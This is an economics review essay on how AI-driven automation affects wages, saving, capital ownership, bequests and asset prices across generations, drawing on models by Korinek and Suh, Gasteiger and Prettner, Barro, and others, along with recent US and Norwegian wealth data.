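If programmers can charge every firm for using their code, more durable code raises long-run welfare by 11.5 percent. If code becomes free one generation after someone writes it, service workers gain only 8 percent and programmers lose 9.7 percent. Programmers can no longer sell future use, so they earn nothing extra from writing code that lasts. In the next period, the free code more than doubles the number of new firms. It also makes new code less valuable, and 30 percent of programmers leave for services. Lower pay then reduces saving and capital.

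Free code also brings more competition, and Benzell and colleagues find that it raises welfare in the short term. Their comparison favors ownership partly because of how the model is set up. When firms can enter freely and code has an owner, the model holds the value of an additional unit of code constant, so a growing stock of code cannot drive down programmers' pay. If the number of firms were fixed, the bust could return even with strong property rights. People write all new code in the model, so the case for paying programmers would be weaker if AI systems wrote most of it.

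### The race between automation and capital accumulation

In the models so far, some work is permanently safe from machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by contrast, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide production into many small tasks and let the fraction $\Phi$ that machines can do grow. One task is a poor substitute for another, but a person and a unit of capital can do an automated task equally well.

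Workers have an advantage as long as the tasks only they can do keep all of them busy. With $K$ units of capital and $L$ workers, this requires

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

If capital and labor are equally plentiful, workers lose the advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, they keep it until machines can do 91 percent. Beyond these thresholds, some people have to work on tasks that machines can also do, and the wage equals the return on capital, $A$, the amount one unit of capital produces.

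Automation affects wages in two ways before that happens. It raises output by using plentiful capital in place of scarce labor, which increases the value of the remaining human tasks. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks. With a fixed capital stock, wages rise while the first effect is stronger, then fall once the second overtakes it. In one example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. Rising wages early on are therefore weak evidence that later automation will be harmless.

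Adding capital delays the fall. Let $a$ be the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks each year, and let $G = sA - d$ be the long-run growth rate of capital when the economy saves a fraction $s$ of output and capital wears out at rate $d$. If some human-only tasks always remain, long-run wage growth is

$$g_w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{1-\sigma} & \text{if } a \le (1-\sigma)G \\[2ex] \dfrac{G-a}{\sigma} & \text{if } (1-\sigma)G < a \le G \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } a > G \end{cases}$$

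where $\sigma$, which is below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When automation is slow, it limits growth, and faster automation raises wages faster. At intermediate speeds capital becomes the limit, and faster automation slows wage growth. If automation outpaces capital permanently, the wage falls to $A$ and stays there.

Korinek and Suh set $A$ and $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $d$ at 0.1, and the household in their model ends up saving 56 percent of output. Capital can then grow by 18 percent a year. If the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year. It drops to 8 percent when the share shrinks by 14 percent a year, and wages collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year.

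These limits are generous because the assumed saving rate is so high. If the economy saved 30 percent of output, capital could grow by only 5 percent a year. Wage growth would peak when the share of human-only tasks shrank by 2.5 percent a year, and wages would collapse if it shrank by more than 5 percent.

Whether wages keep rising also depends on where saving comes from. Korinek and Suh model a single household that lives forever, so a falling labor share does not by itself reduce saving. At intermediate speeds of automation, wages grow more slowly than output, so labor's share shrinks toward zero. If all saving came from wages, as in the two-period model, saving would also shrink relative to output, and capital could not keep growing fast enough to hold wages up.

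No saving rate protects wages if machines can eventually do every task. In a scenario where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Wages do better if AI quickly takes over many tasks but the harder ones take much longer to automate. In that case, wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

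Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital accumulation eventually stalls and automation outpaces it. In one simulation where such a resource earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even though some tasks always remain for people. If AI also speeds up research, $A$ rises, which raises the wage of people who compete directly with machines. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

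Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, or slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, holding automation to the pace that maximizes wage growth makes wages grow steadily instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost everything it could have produced.

### Later work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar long-run result. Once computing power can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of income approaches zero. That value depends on what the same computing power could produce elsewhere.

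Some newer models support the emphasis on capital. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates an economy without capital accumulation, where wages rise at first because capital becomes more productive, until displacement cancels the whole gain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case where automation increases output, consumption and the capital stock together, assuming that productivity gains are large and that automation makes little of the existing capital obsolete. In Yango's baseline, wages rise as AI replaces people in some tasks but makes labor as a whole more productive.

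Average wages can also rise while jobs disappear. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of tasks that disappears only when machines can do all of them. If machines can do 95 percent of tasks, and each job is a random set of tasks, only 5 percent of single-task jobs still need a person, compared with about 40 percent of ten-task jobs. As automation approaches completion, total labor income and the number of human jobs can shrink at the same rate. Pay in the remaining jobs then holds steady or even rises.

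## Whether capital owners' saving can replace workers' saving

In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can keep growing while labor's share of income shrinks, because the household saves out of all its income, including returns on capital. In the two-period model, only wages pay for new capital. Whether automation runs short of capital therefore depends on who saves. Having enough capital does not settle whether people born later will own any of it.

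### When only workers save

To isolate the role of saving, Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, compare economies that have the same technology but different savers. A robot in their model does exactly what a worker does, and both need machines to work with. With one worker, $M$ machines and $Z$ robots,

$$Y_t = A M_t^{\alpha}(1+Z_t)^{1-\alpha}$$

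where $\alpha$ is the share of output that goes to machines. A robot earns the same wage as a worker, because it does the same job. Savers buy both robots and machines only if the two pay equally well:

$$(1-\alpha)A\left(\frac{M}{1+Z}\right)^{\alpha} = \alpha A\left(\frac{1+Z}{M}\right)^{1-\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{M}{1+Z}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; w = R = A\,\alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha}$$

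The wage depends only on $A$ and $\alpha$. More robots would lower it, but they also make machines more profitable by making them scarcer relative to workers and robots. Savers then buy more machines until that ratio returns to its old level, which restores the wage. Since each worker, robot and machine earns $w$, output is $w(1+K)$, where $K$ is all capital, and each additional unit of capital adds $w$ to output no matter how much capital there already is.

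Such an economy could grow forever, but it doesn't if people save only out of their wages. If $s$ is the share of income that savers put aside, next period's capital is

$$K_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s\,w & \text{if people save only from wages} \\ s\,w\,(1+K_t) & \text{if they save from all income} \end{cases}$$

If people save only from wages, capital stays the same from one generation to the next, but if they save from all income, it grows without limit whenever $sw$ is above 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is one third, $s$ is 30 percent and $A$ is 8, which makes the wage about 4.2. Saving from wages leaves every generation with 1.27 units of capital. Starting from the same 1.27 units, saving from all income gives the next three generations 2.88, 4.93 and 7.53 units, and growth eventually settles at 27 percent per generation.

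Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli reached a more general result in 1992, in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth*. People who live for a limited time and inherit nothing have to buy the whole capital stock out of their wages. If wages don't keep pace with capital, growth stops unless someone transfers income to the young.

Gasteiger and Prettner find that the economy still stagnates after several changes to the model. If people work for two periods and retire in a third, the middle-aged save some of the returns on their earlier savings. But they spend everything before they die, so each cohort's wealth remains a fixed multiple of its wages. Growth also stops if the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 2. More capital then does raise wages, but eventually only in proportion to the square root of the capital stock. Doubling capital therefore raises wages and saving by about 41 percent,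 too little to replace the doubled stock.

They report the same result when parents leave bequests, but in that case it depends on setting $A$ to 1. At that value, a unit of capital returns only about half a unit a generation later, so no amount of saving could keep the economy growing. If $A$ were 8, parents who passed on 30 percent of their total income would restart growth.

Gasteiger and Prettner do not predict stagnation. They consider it an empirical question whether the two-period model or one with a single long-lived household better describes how people build up wealth.

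### Saving from wages and saving from profits

Economists separated the two sources of saving long before anyone modeled robots. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1955 that total saving depends on how income divides between wages and profits, because people save different fractions of each. Applied to the running example, this gives

$$K_{t+1} = s_w\,w + s_p\,\Theta K_t$$

where $s_w$ is the share of wages that people save, still 30 percent, and $s_p$ is the share of capital income that they save, which has been zero so far. Capital settles down if $s_p\Theta$ is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

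A little saving by owners greatly reduces the loss of capital. When robot productivity rises from 2 to 4, capital falls by 29 percent in the long run if owners save nothing, but by only 6 percent if they save a tenth of their capital income. Capital rises if they save more than about 11 percent, and it never stops growing if they save 25 percent or more.

Capital income here includes the original investment, so a saving rate of 25 percent is less demanding than it sounds. Of every 4 units an owner receives, 1 replaces worn-out capital, so an owner who spends all the profit but none of the principal already saves 25 percent. Capital runs short in the two-period model because retirees spend the principal too. Owners' saving can replace workers' saving only if the wealth remains after its owners die, which usually means that they leave it to someone.

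Edhan and Hellman apply Kaldor's accounting to AI. They treat it as "artificial labor", which does people's work but which investors can own and add to like any other capital. Physical capital receives a share $\alpha$ of output, and artificial labor receives a fraction $q$ of the rest. If owners save fractions $\sigma_K$ and $\sigma_\Lambda$ of these two kinds of income, saving that does not come from wages is

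$$\Sigma^E = \left[\sigma_K\,\alpha + \sigma_\Lambda(1-\alpha)\,q\right]Y$$

The economy reaches breakaway once owners' saving, $\Sigma^E$, covers the cost of maintaining and extending automation. Suppose that cost is 20 percent of output, conventional capital earns a third of all income ($\alpha = 1/3$), and owners save 30 percent of their income from both conventional capital and AI. Their saving then covers the cost once AI earns half of the remaining income ($q = 1/2$). Workers still earn a third of all income at that point, so automation can become independent of their saving long before it makes their labor unnecessary.

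Automation doesn't necessarily stay independent of workers' saving. Each further step has to generate enough extra saving to cover its extra cost. That saving can come from higher output or from a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI. If a step raises $q$ from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers output by 5 percent, for example, owners' saving still rises by about 6 percent. Automation can therefore keep financing itself even while it reduces output. In the model, it reduces output if artificial labor is scarce compared with the effective human labor it displaces.

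Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who rely on workers' savings may start to reduce that reliance while those savings are still worth having. Doing so can benefit investors if they expect wages to shrink and if outside finance costs more than their own.

These saving rates and costs are assumptions, so the theory doesn't establish how close a real economy is to financing its own automation. It does show which numbers matter, and of these, capital owners' saving rate has the most evidence behind it.

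### How much the rich save

American data suggest that capital owners do save. *Sufi Masterclass*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Amir Sufi, cites 2004 estimates by Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes. Households between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income saved about 17 percent of their income, while the top 5 percent saved 37 percent and the top 1 percent saved 51 percent.

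Some of that gap may come from people who have one unusually good year and save much of that income. But Sufi also cites work by Ludwig Straub in which consumption rises less than proportionately with average income, and evidence that the rich save more than others born in the same years. A bigger problem here is that these figures group people by total income. Many top earners receive large salaries, so the data do not show how much people save out of profits alone.

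Caballero builds a model around the same pattern. Workers own nothing and spend their whole wage, while owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. In a steady state, the annual return at which they are content to hold wealth $W$, this time not counting the original investment, is

$$R(W) = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where $\rho$ measures their impatience and $\theta$ the strength of their desire for wealth. If $\rho$ is 5 percent, owners with almost no wealth require a return of 5 percent, but owners with wealth of $1/\theta$ settle for 2.5 percent. As AI moves income toward them, they become willing to hold more capital at a lower return. This can give the economy two possible resting places, one with little capital and a high interest rate and another with much more capital and a lower rate.

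The economy moves from one to the other only if investors overestimate the return on AI for a while. The resulting high share prices set off an investment boom, which has to last until enough capital is in place. If investors lose optimism too soon, the economy drifts back to where it began. Caballero's numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. As possible support, he cites Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI releases. But yields can fall for many other reasons, including fears about future growth.

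### What the rich finance

Most of these models assume that each dollar saved becomes a dollar of machines, but the recent history of the United States is less encouraging. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, find that the annual saving of the top 1 percent has risen by 3 to 4 percent of national income since the early 1980s, but investment has not risen. Instead, the bottom 90 percent and the government saved less. When traced through banks and funds, about half of the financial assets that the rich accumulated were claims on household and government debt.

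In a later version, which uses tax records from 1963 to 2019, Mian and colleagues conclude that the extra saving by the rich paid for much of the increase in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and for the growth of federal debt afterward. The rich made up for lower saving by everyone else, but much of their money paid for other people's consumption and government deficits, and little of it paid for additional equipment.

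AI could change this by giving savers more to invest in. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that the industry expects worldwide AI-related investment to grow from $500 billion to $3–4 trillion a year by 2030. If world output is then about $140 trillion and the world saves a quarter of it, that investment would take up roughly a tenth of all saving. This is a large share for one technology, but it would not obviously require ordinary workers' savings.

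Even well-funded companies need customers to make investment worthwhile. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* simulates an economy with two types of households that spend different fractions of an additional dollar. In one scenario, productivity stalls before the technology reaches its limit because demand is too low to justify more capacity. The robot models in the previous sections rule this out by assuming that all saving is invested. If that assumption fails, the high saving rate that was supposed to finance automation may help hold it back by reducing demand.

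So far, rich Americans seem to be spending some of their gains. Innes McFee, the chief executive of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, estimates that AI has raised US household wealth by more than 7 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the increase went to people with high incomes, who spend more when their assets rise in value. Their spending helps with the shortage of customers, but it also means that a dollar of new wealth on paper is not a dollar of new saving. Part of the increase in wealth is a higher price for existing assets.

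### What more capital does for wages

If owners do finance enough capital, workers who own none of it can still gain through higher wages. How much they gain depends on what happens to the return on capital. If savers would supply any amount of capital at the old return, competition for workers would tend to pass the benefits of a better technology on to wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) argues that automation instead raises the return on wealth, so owners keep part of the benefit and wages can stagnate. In the paper's model, families occasionally lose or spend their fortunes, so saving never grows enough to push the return all the way back down.

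Moll and colleagues find that the returns relevant to their theory have risen, even though interest rates fell in the decades before the pandemic. They reach this finding by distinguishing productive assets from safe ones, such as government bonds. They also attribute part of the growth in income and wealth inequality to automation.

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) is more optimistic about long-run wages. Only capitalists and skilled workers save in its model, so lower unskilled wages don't reduce the saving that funds investment. Robots replace labor more easily than traditional capital does. Real wages fall at first but later rise above their old level, because savers also build up traditional capital, which makes workers more productive. Berg and colleagues warn, however, that the recovery "can easily take generations". Someone who is 25 when wages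 start to fall could retire before they recover. Owners' saving can therefore restore wages in the long run and still leave one or two cohorts worse off for their entire working lives.

Wages never fall below their starting level in Caballero's model. If the investment boom fails, they return to that level. If it succeeds, new capital first goes into equipment that people use, and wages rise. Once AI becomes worth buying, new capital goes into both AI and equipment, and wages stay flat for the same reason as in Gasteiger and Prettner's economy. Later, electricity, data or the ability of organizations to absorb AI limits how much of it the economy can use. Additional capital then has to go into equipment again, and wages start rising again, even though workers' share of income is much lower than before.

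This favorable result comes from adding capital while AI itself stays as good as it was. In the flat phase, the wage is

$$w = (1-\alpha)A\left(\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\gamma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of human work that one unit of AI capital can do. If $\alpha$ is one third and $\gamma$ doubles, the wage in this phase falls by 21 percent. Better AI hurts workers here much as it does in the running example. Workers come out ahead only if the extra equipment that owners eventually pay for outweighs that loss.

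### Who owns the new capital

In 1962, Luigi Pasinetti pointed out that Kaldor's theory overlooked the profits workers earn on the capital they own through saving. The share of capital they end up owning depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with other people's.

Suppose, in the running example, that half of all capital belongs to families who never work and who pass their wealth on. They save half of their capital income, which keeps their wealth constant when the return is 2. When the return rises to 4, saving half doubles their wealth every generation. Everyone else still saves 30 percent of their wages and spends the proceeds in retirement.

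| | Before | First period with better robots | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Output | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.73 | 3.04 |
| Wage | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Workers' share of capital | 50% | 50% | 26% | 15% | 8% |

This economy has no shortage of capital, and by the fourth period output is five times its level before the improvement. Yet every later cohort of workers still loses 13 percent, as in the original example, because the wage and the return are the same. The heirs of the owning families, who belong to the same cohorts, are many times richer than their great-grandparents. An average over everyone born in a given period would hide both the workers' loss and the heirs' gain.

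Workers do better if their families also pass on wealth. If they saved and passed on 20 percent of all their income, including returns, their wealth would level off at 0.19 per worker, about three times what they have in the table. At 30 percent, it would keep growing, eventually by 20 percent per generation, but the owning families would still pull ahead because their wealth doubles. In the long run, the economy's growth rate depends on the group whose wealth grows fastest, and everyone else's saving mainly determines how much they own themselves.

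Some newer models include households with very little wealth. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* includes a case where automation increases the capital stock. Households with little capital still pay for their consumption mostly out of wages and transfers, and they benefit from the larger capital stock only to the extent that it raises their pay or the government shares some of the proceeds.

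Ownership can also affect the amount of saving. Edhan and Hellman describe *Who Owns the AI?*, an April 2026 paper by Guillermo Lagarda, Gabriel Marin and Paulina Verastegui, as a study of how the ownership of AI capital shapes household income, saving and capital formation. Edhan and Hellman themselves fix saving rates by type of income, so a dollar of profit adds the same amount to investment whoever receives it. That assumption fails if retirees spend most of their dividends and billionaires reinvest theirs. Spreading ownership widely could then leave later cohorts with a larger share of a smaller capital stock, unless the new owners preserve what they receive.

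### When the savers live abroad

Foreign savers can fill the gap if a country's residents save too little, but they also receive the income from the robots they pay for. In the running example, gross domestic product, which counts everything made within the country, could grow without limit while its residents' income stayed the same.

International payments for technology give some idea of how large such flows could become. The European Central Bank reported in a March 2026 speech, published by the BIS, that euro-area payments to US-based owners of intellectual property had increased fivefold in a decade. The bank sees this as consistent with American investment raising productivity in Europe, since not every country has to develop the technology itself. European workers could therefore gain even if Americans collect the profits. Some of the profits also go to Europeans, because European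 pension funds and households own shares in American companies.

Over several generations, countries that save a lot would come to resemble the owning families in the table. Suppose robots pay 4 everywhere, and people in one country save 30 percent of all their income while people in another save 20 percent. Wealth in the first country eventually grows by 20 percent per generation, while wealth in the second levels off. Savers from the first country would eventually own nearly all the robots in both. Young workers would earn the same wage in both countries, but only the first would have growing wealth to pass on or tax.

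## Inheritance and asset prices

The two-period model assumes that retirees spend everything they own before they die and that a unit of capital always costs one unit of output. In practice, parents often leave money to their children, which can pass part of the gains from automation to the people whose wages fall. Asset prices also change. If expected AI profits push up the price of shares and land, current owners gain before the next generation of savers has bought any.

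### Parents who care about their children

Robert Barro argued in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974) that bequests can make separate generations behave like one household that lives forever. In his model, parents care about their children's welfare, and those children care about their own children's. If machines move $1,000 from a child's wages to a parent's profits, the parent leaves $1,000 more and nobody's consumption changes. Taxing retirees to pay for transfers to the young also has no effect, because parents cut their bequests by the amount of the tax. The argument works only for parents who want to leave a bequest, since those who would rather leave nothing keep the extra $1,000.

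Ghazanchyan and colleagues add such parents to Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which machines replace unskilled young workers. If each parent has one child, the parent maximizes

$$V_t = U_t + \psi V_{t+1}$$

where $U_t$ is welfare from the parent's own consumption and $\psi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the parent puts on the child's welfare. Leaving one more unit costs the parent $(1-\varphi)/c_{2,t+1}$. It gives the child $\varphi/c_{1,t+1}$, which the parent multiplies by $\psi$. The best bequest makes the cost and the benefit equal. Combining this with the rule for saving in the two-period model gives

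$$\frac{c_{1,t+1}}{c_{1,t}} = \psi R_{t+1}$$

Each generation of a family that leaves bequests therefore consumes $\psi R$ times as much as the one before. If the return stays constant, bequests grow without limit when $\psi$ is above $1/R$ and eventually stop when it is below. The same condition applies to the household that lives forever, with its patience $\beta$ in place of altruism $\psi$.

With the paper's parameters, the level of altruism above which parents leave bequests is 0.35 before the machines improve and 0.28 after they become 35 percent more productive. (The paper also gives a threshold of 0.26, which does not follow from its equations.) Parents with an altruism of 0.3 therefore leave nothing at first but begin to leave bequests after the improvement, and consumption then grows by about 6 percent per generation.

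Ghazanchyan and colleagues conclude that sufficiently altruistic parents keep later generations from being made worse off, but their simulation cannot test this. In their first proposition, better machines lower the welfare of every generation after the initial owners. But with the parameters the paper uses, later generations gain about 3 percent even without bequests, so there is no loss for bequests to reverse.

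The running example is a harder test because later cohorts lose 13 percent without bequests. The improvement in robots lowers the altruism threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The table includes only each cohort's own consumption and again assumes that savers foresee the improvement.

| Weight on the child's welfare | Cohort retiring as robots improve | Next cohort | Second cohort after | Third cohort after |
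|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +23% | −13% | −13% | −13% |
| 0.2 | +21% | −3% | −13% | −13% |
| 0.3 | +6% | +28% | +53% | +84% |

At a weight of 0.2, retirees share a little of their windfall with their children, who then leave nothing to their own children, so the full loss is delayed by one generation. At 0.3, every cohort gains, but this requires the cohort that retires as robots improve to give up most of its own gain and leave each child an inheritance worth about three quarters of the child's lifetime wages.

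### Do parents behave this way?

A weight of 0.25 is not obviously unrealistic. Over a thirty-year generation, it equals discounting a child's welfare by about 4.7 percent a year. But how parents respond to a change in their children's income is better evidence than an assumed weight. *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1997) estimated this response using data on American parents who were already giving money to their children. Barro's argument predicts that if a dollar of income moves from child to parent, the parent gives the child a dollar more. The paper estimated an increase of less than 13 cents. At that rate, parents would replace only about an eighth of the pay their children lost. The study covers gifts during life, and parents might make up some of the difference in their wills.

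Many families leave no inheritance. Ghazanchyan and colleagues report that about half of households plan to leave an estate, citing John Laitner and Thomas Juster. The study they cite surveyed retirees with TIAA-CREF, a pension provider for university staff. These retirees are better off than most people, so the share in the whole population may well be lower.

A large estate need not reflect altruism. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, people do not know how long they will live, and state pensions are their only income guaranteed for life. They keep savings in reserve and often die before spending them, so bequests in the model are substantial but unintended. Higher returns on capital would make these estates larger, but a fall in children's wages would give parents no reason to leave more.

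Estates also go to relatively few people, because families without wealth have nothing to leave. The typical net worth of the richest tenth of American families was $3.6 million in 2025, 31 percent more than in 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Children of these families could lose their wages to machines and still live well. Doubling the return on capital would add nothing to the estate of a family with no savings.

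Timing limits the benefit too. In the model, heirs receive their money at the start of their working lives, but a parent who has a child at 30 and dies at 85 leaves the estate to a 55-year-old. Few lenders would accept an expected inheritance as security, so a 25-year-old who cannot find work gains little from it for decades. Parents can help sooner by paying for education or a first home, but only if they are willing and able to part with money they may still need.

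### Families that leave nothing

Ghazanchyan and colleagues simulate 1,000 households that differ in altruism, with average altruism set so that only half can leave a bequest. If schooling is private, parents put as much into their children's education as into bequests, and average income keeps growing. If a tax on savings pays for public schooling, parents leave no bequests for several generations. But public schooling makes skills more equal over time, while under private schooling the differences widen after machines improve. A 5 percent levy on the machines of families that leave bequests, paid to families that don't, raises the recipients' consumption in youth and old age.

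In the simulation, "poor" families are those that leave no bequests. They start with the same income and skills as the other families but care less about their children's welfare. Parents who are poor in the ordinary sense may care just as much and still have nothing to give. A transfer to their children would be more effective than Barro's argument suggests, because these parents have no planned bequests to cut.

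The government can also act in place of parents. In the paper's version without bequests, it takes 10 percent of retirees' machines when the machines improve, keeps that stock permanently and pays the net income to each new generation of workers. Later cohorts are 11 percent better off in consumption-equivalent terms than before the improvement. Without the levy they would have gained about 3 percent, so it adds roughly 8 percent. The model's equations imply that if the improvement is unexpected, retirees' income still rises by 14 percent, compared with 22 percent without the levy.

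A last variant adds AI as a machine that replaces skilled labor. Since all skilled workers in the model are old, this AI competes with the old instead of the young. The unskilled wage rises by about 2 percent when AI becomes 16 percent more productive and ordinary machines 6 percent, but falls by about 2 percent if both improve by 16 percent. Ghazanchyan and colleagues conclude that AI benefits all generations, but the wage gain depends on AI replacing experienced workers faster than other machines replace beginners. AI that mainly does junior work would have the opposite effect.

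### Buying into the gains

Assuming a fixed price for capital is reasonable for robots, because firms would build more of them if the price rose. But nobody can create more land in the center of a city, and competitors cannot easily copy a company with strong patents or a dominant position. News of higher future profits therefore raises the price of such assets immediately.

Suppose an asset pays $4 a year forever and investors require a 4 percent annual return. Its price is the yearly income divided by the required return, or $100. AI could change the income, the required return or both.

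| | Yearly income | Required return | Price | Income that $100 of saving buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $4 | 4% | $100 | $4 |
| AI doubles the asset's income | $8 | 4% | $200 | $4 |
| Investors accept a lower return | $4 | 2% | $200 | $2 |
| AI doubles income and returns everywhere | $8 | 8% | $100 | $8 |

If AI doubles the asset's income, whoever owns it on the day of the news gains $100. A young person who saves $100 the next day can buy only half of it and receives $4 a year, the same as before, because the price already includes the AI profits. If the price doubles instead because investors accept a lower return, later savers do worse, since they pay twice as much for the same income. Later savers share in the gains only if AI also raises the return on new savings, as it does in the running example.

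With that higher return, later cohorts in the running example lose 13 percent. If asset prices rose enough to hold the return at 2, they would lose 29 percent, the same as the fall in their wages.

Expensive land can also reduce the amount of productive capital. *Asset-price redistribution* (Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) includes a two-generation model in which the young save a fixed share of their income, buy all the land from the old and put the rest into productive capital. If the young save 100 and land costs 40, they have 60 left for capital. If the price of land rises to 60, they have only 40 left, and the old spend the extra 20. In economies where equipment makes workers more productive, having less capital would lower the next generation's wages.

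In the same model, land prices fall when capital becomes more productive but land does not, because savers prefer capital. Old landowners lose, while young savers gain from both cheaper land and higher returns. If only the income from land rises, the old gain and the young break even. Better robots could therefore hurt a retiree whose wealth is in land, unless they also made the land more valuable to use.

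### Sellers and buyers in Norway

Fagereng and colleagues also measure who gained when asset prices rose for reasons other than higher income from the assets. A person's gain depends on what they sell:

$$\text{Gain} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} R^{-t} \times \text{Sales}_t \times \text{Price deviation}_t$$

Purchases count as negative sales, the price deviation is the part of the price that growth in the asset's income does not explain, and $R$ is one plus the yearly discount rate. Someone who sells a house for $100,000 more than its income justifies gains $100,000, and the buyer loses the same amount. An owner who never sells is richer on paper but can't consume more. Higher dividends or rents, by contrast, benefit every owner.

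Fagereng and colleagues apply the formula to Norwegian records of asset transactions from 1994 to 2019. They find that people who were 15 or younger at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 on average, while those who were 30 or older gained around $22,000. The young lost mainly because they were buying homes whose prices had risen much faster than rents, and cheaper mortgages made up for only part of the extra cost. Outcomes varied much more between individuals than between cohorts, from a loss of $185,000 at the 1st percentile to a gain of $273,000 at the 99th. The wealthiest 1 percent of adults of each age gained $73,000 on average.

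Norwegian households as a whole gained at the expense of their government, whose sovereign wealth fund was buying assets as prices rose. Households will eventually pay for this through lower transfers or higher taxes. *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality* (Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues) finds a similar pattern by age and wealth, in which young people with little wealth lose most and wealthy older people gain.

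The Norwegian results are better evidence about who gains than about how large AI's effect would be. Most of the redistribution came through housing, where the yield fell by 5.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.7 for shares. An AI boom would probably affect shares first and would also raise some companies' profits. The age pattern might also be weaker, since Fagereng and colleagues find smaller losses for the young when they allow for uninsurable risks and for price changes after 2019.

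When house prices rise, a person who inherits a house and lives in it for life is unaffected because they don't have to buy one, while someone of the same age without an inheritance has to pay more. Rising prices thus widen the gap between heirs and everyone else in their generation.

### Who owns shares

In the United States, older people own most share wealth. Baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, own 54 percent of stocks and mutual funds but make up 21 percent of the population, according to The Deep Dive's *Baby Boomers Control 54% of US Stock Wealth*, which draws on Federal Reserve data from about 2025. The Silent Generation, born before them, owns another 16 percent and Generation X 22 percent. Millennials own 8 percent, up from 2 percent five years earlier. They still have most of their saving ahead of them, so as a group they will likely buy shares for decades while older generations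 sell.

Share prices matter more to American households than they used to. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, and describes the rally as AI-driven. But *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) finds that only 19.0 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025. Their typical holding was $30,000, up 83 percent from the previous survey. The other families own shares through funds and retirement accounts or own none.

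The age gap in total wealth is widening too. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) finds moderate increases in net worth for most families. Net worth rose 37 percent for families headed by someone aged 75 or older, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. They are now the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families' wealth fell, ABC News reports. AI cannot be the main cause of the long-run trend. The average wealth of households headed by someone 75 or older had already risen from 5 percent above the national average in 1983 to 55 percent above it in 2022, according to BenefitsPRO's *Older Americans' wealth skyrockets, leaving younger Americans behind* (2025). Stocks, homeownership and housing debt all contributed to that change.

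Owners who have not sold could still lose these gains. Glover, Heathcote and colleagues model severe recessions in *Intergenerational Redistribution in the Great Recession* and find that the young do better than the old when asset prices fall much further than wages, because retirees have to sell at low prices and the young can buy. A collapse in AI shares could therefore help young savers if they still had enough income to save.

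### When new companies displace old ones

Older shareholders might receive none of the profits from AI. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) study innovation that takes profits from existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The gains go largely to later generations, who start the companies that replace the old ones. Redistribution then runs from old to young, the reverse of the usual direction.

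New products can hurt existing shareholders by competing with the products their companies already sell. If the number of products rises from 100 to 125 and all are equally profitable, the original 100 earn only 80 percent of total profits. When newcomers own all the additional products, existing shareholders lose unless total profits grow by at least 25 percent. In *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2009), an earlier version of the paper, existing companies also introduce some of the new products, which reduces their owners' losses.

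Older people cannot fully insure against this, because the future founders are not yet around to sign a contract. They can buy shares in existing companies that are likely to innovate, but other investors want the same protection and bid up the price. The model therefore predicts lower average returns on these "growth" shares than on shares in less innovative companies. As evidence, Gârleanu and colleagues find in the 2009 version that differences in consumption between cohorts move with differences in returns between the two types of shares. In the 2012 version, they use such consumption differences to estimate the size of the risk, and find support for the model.

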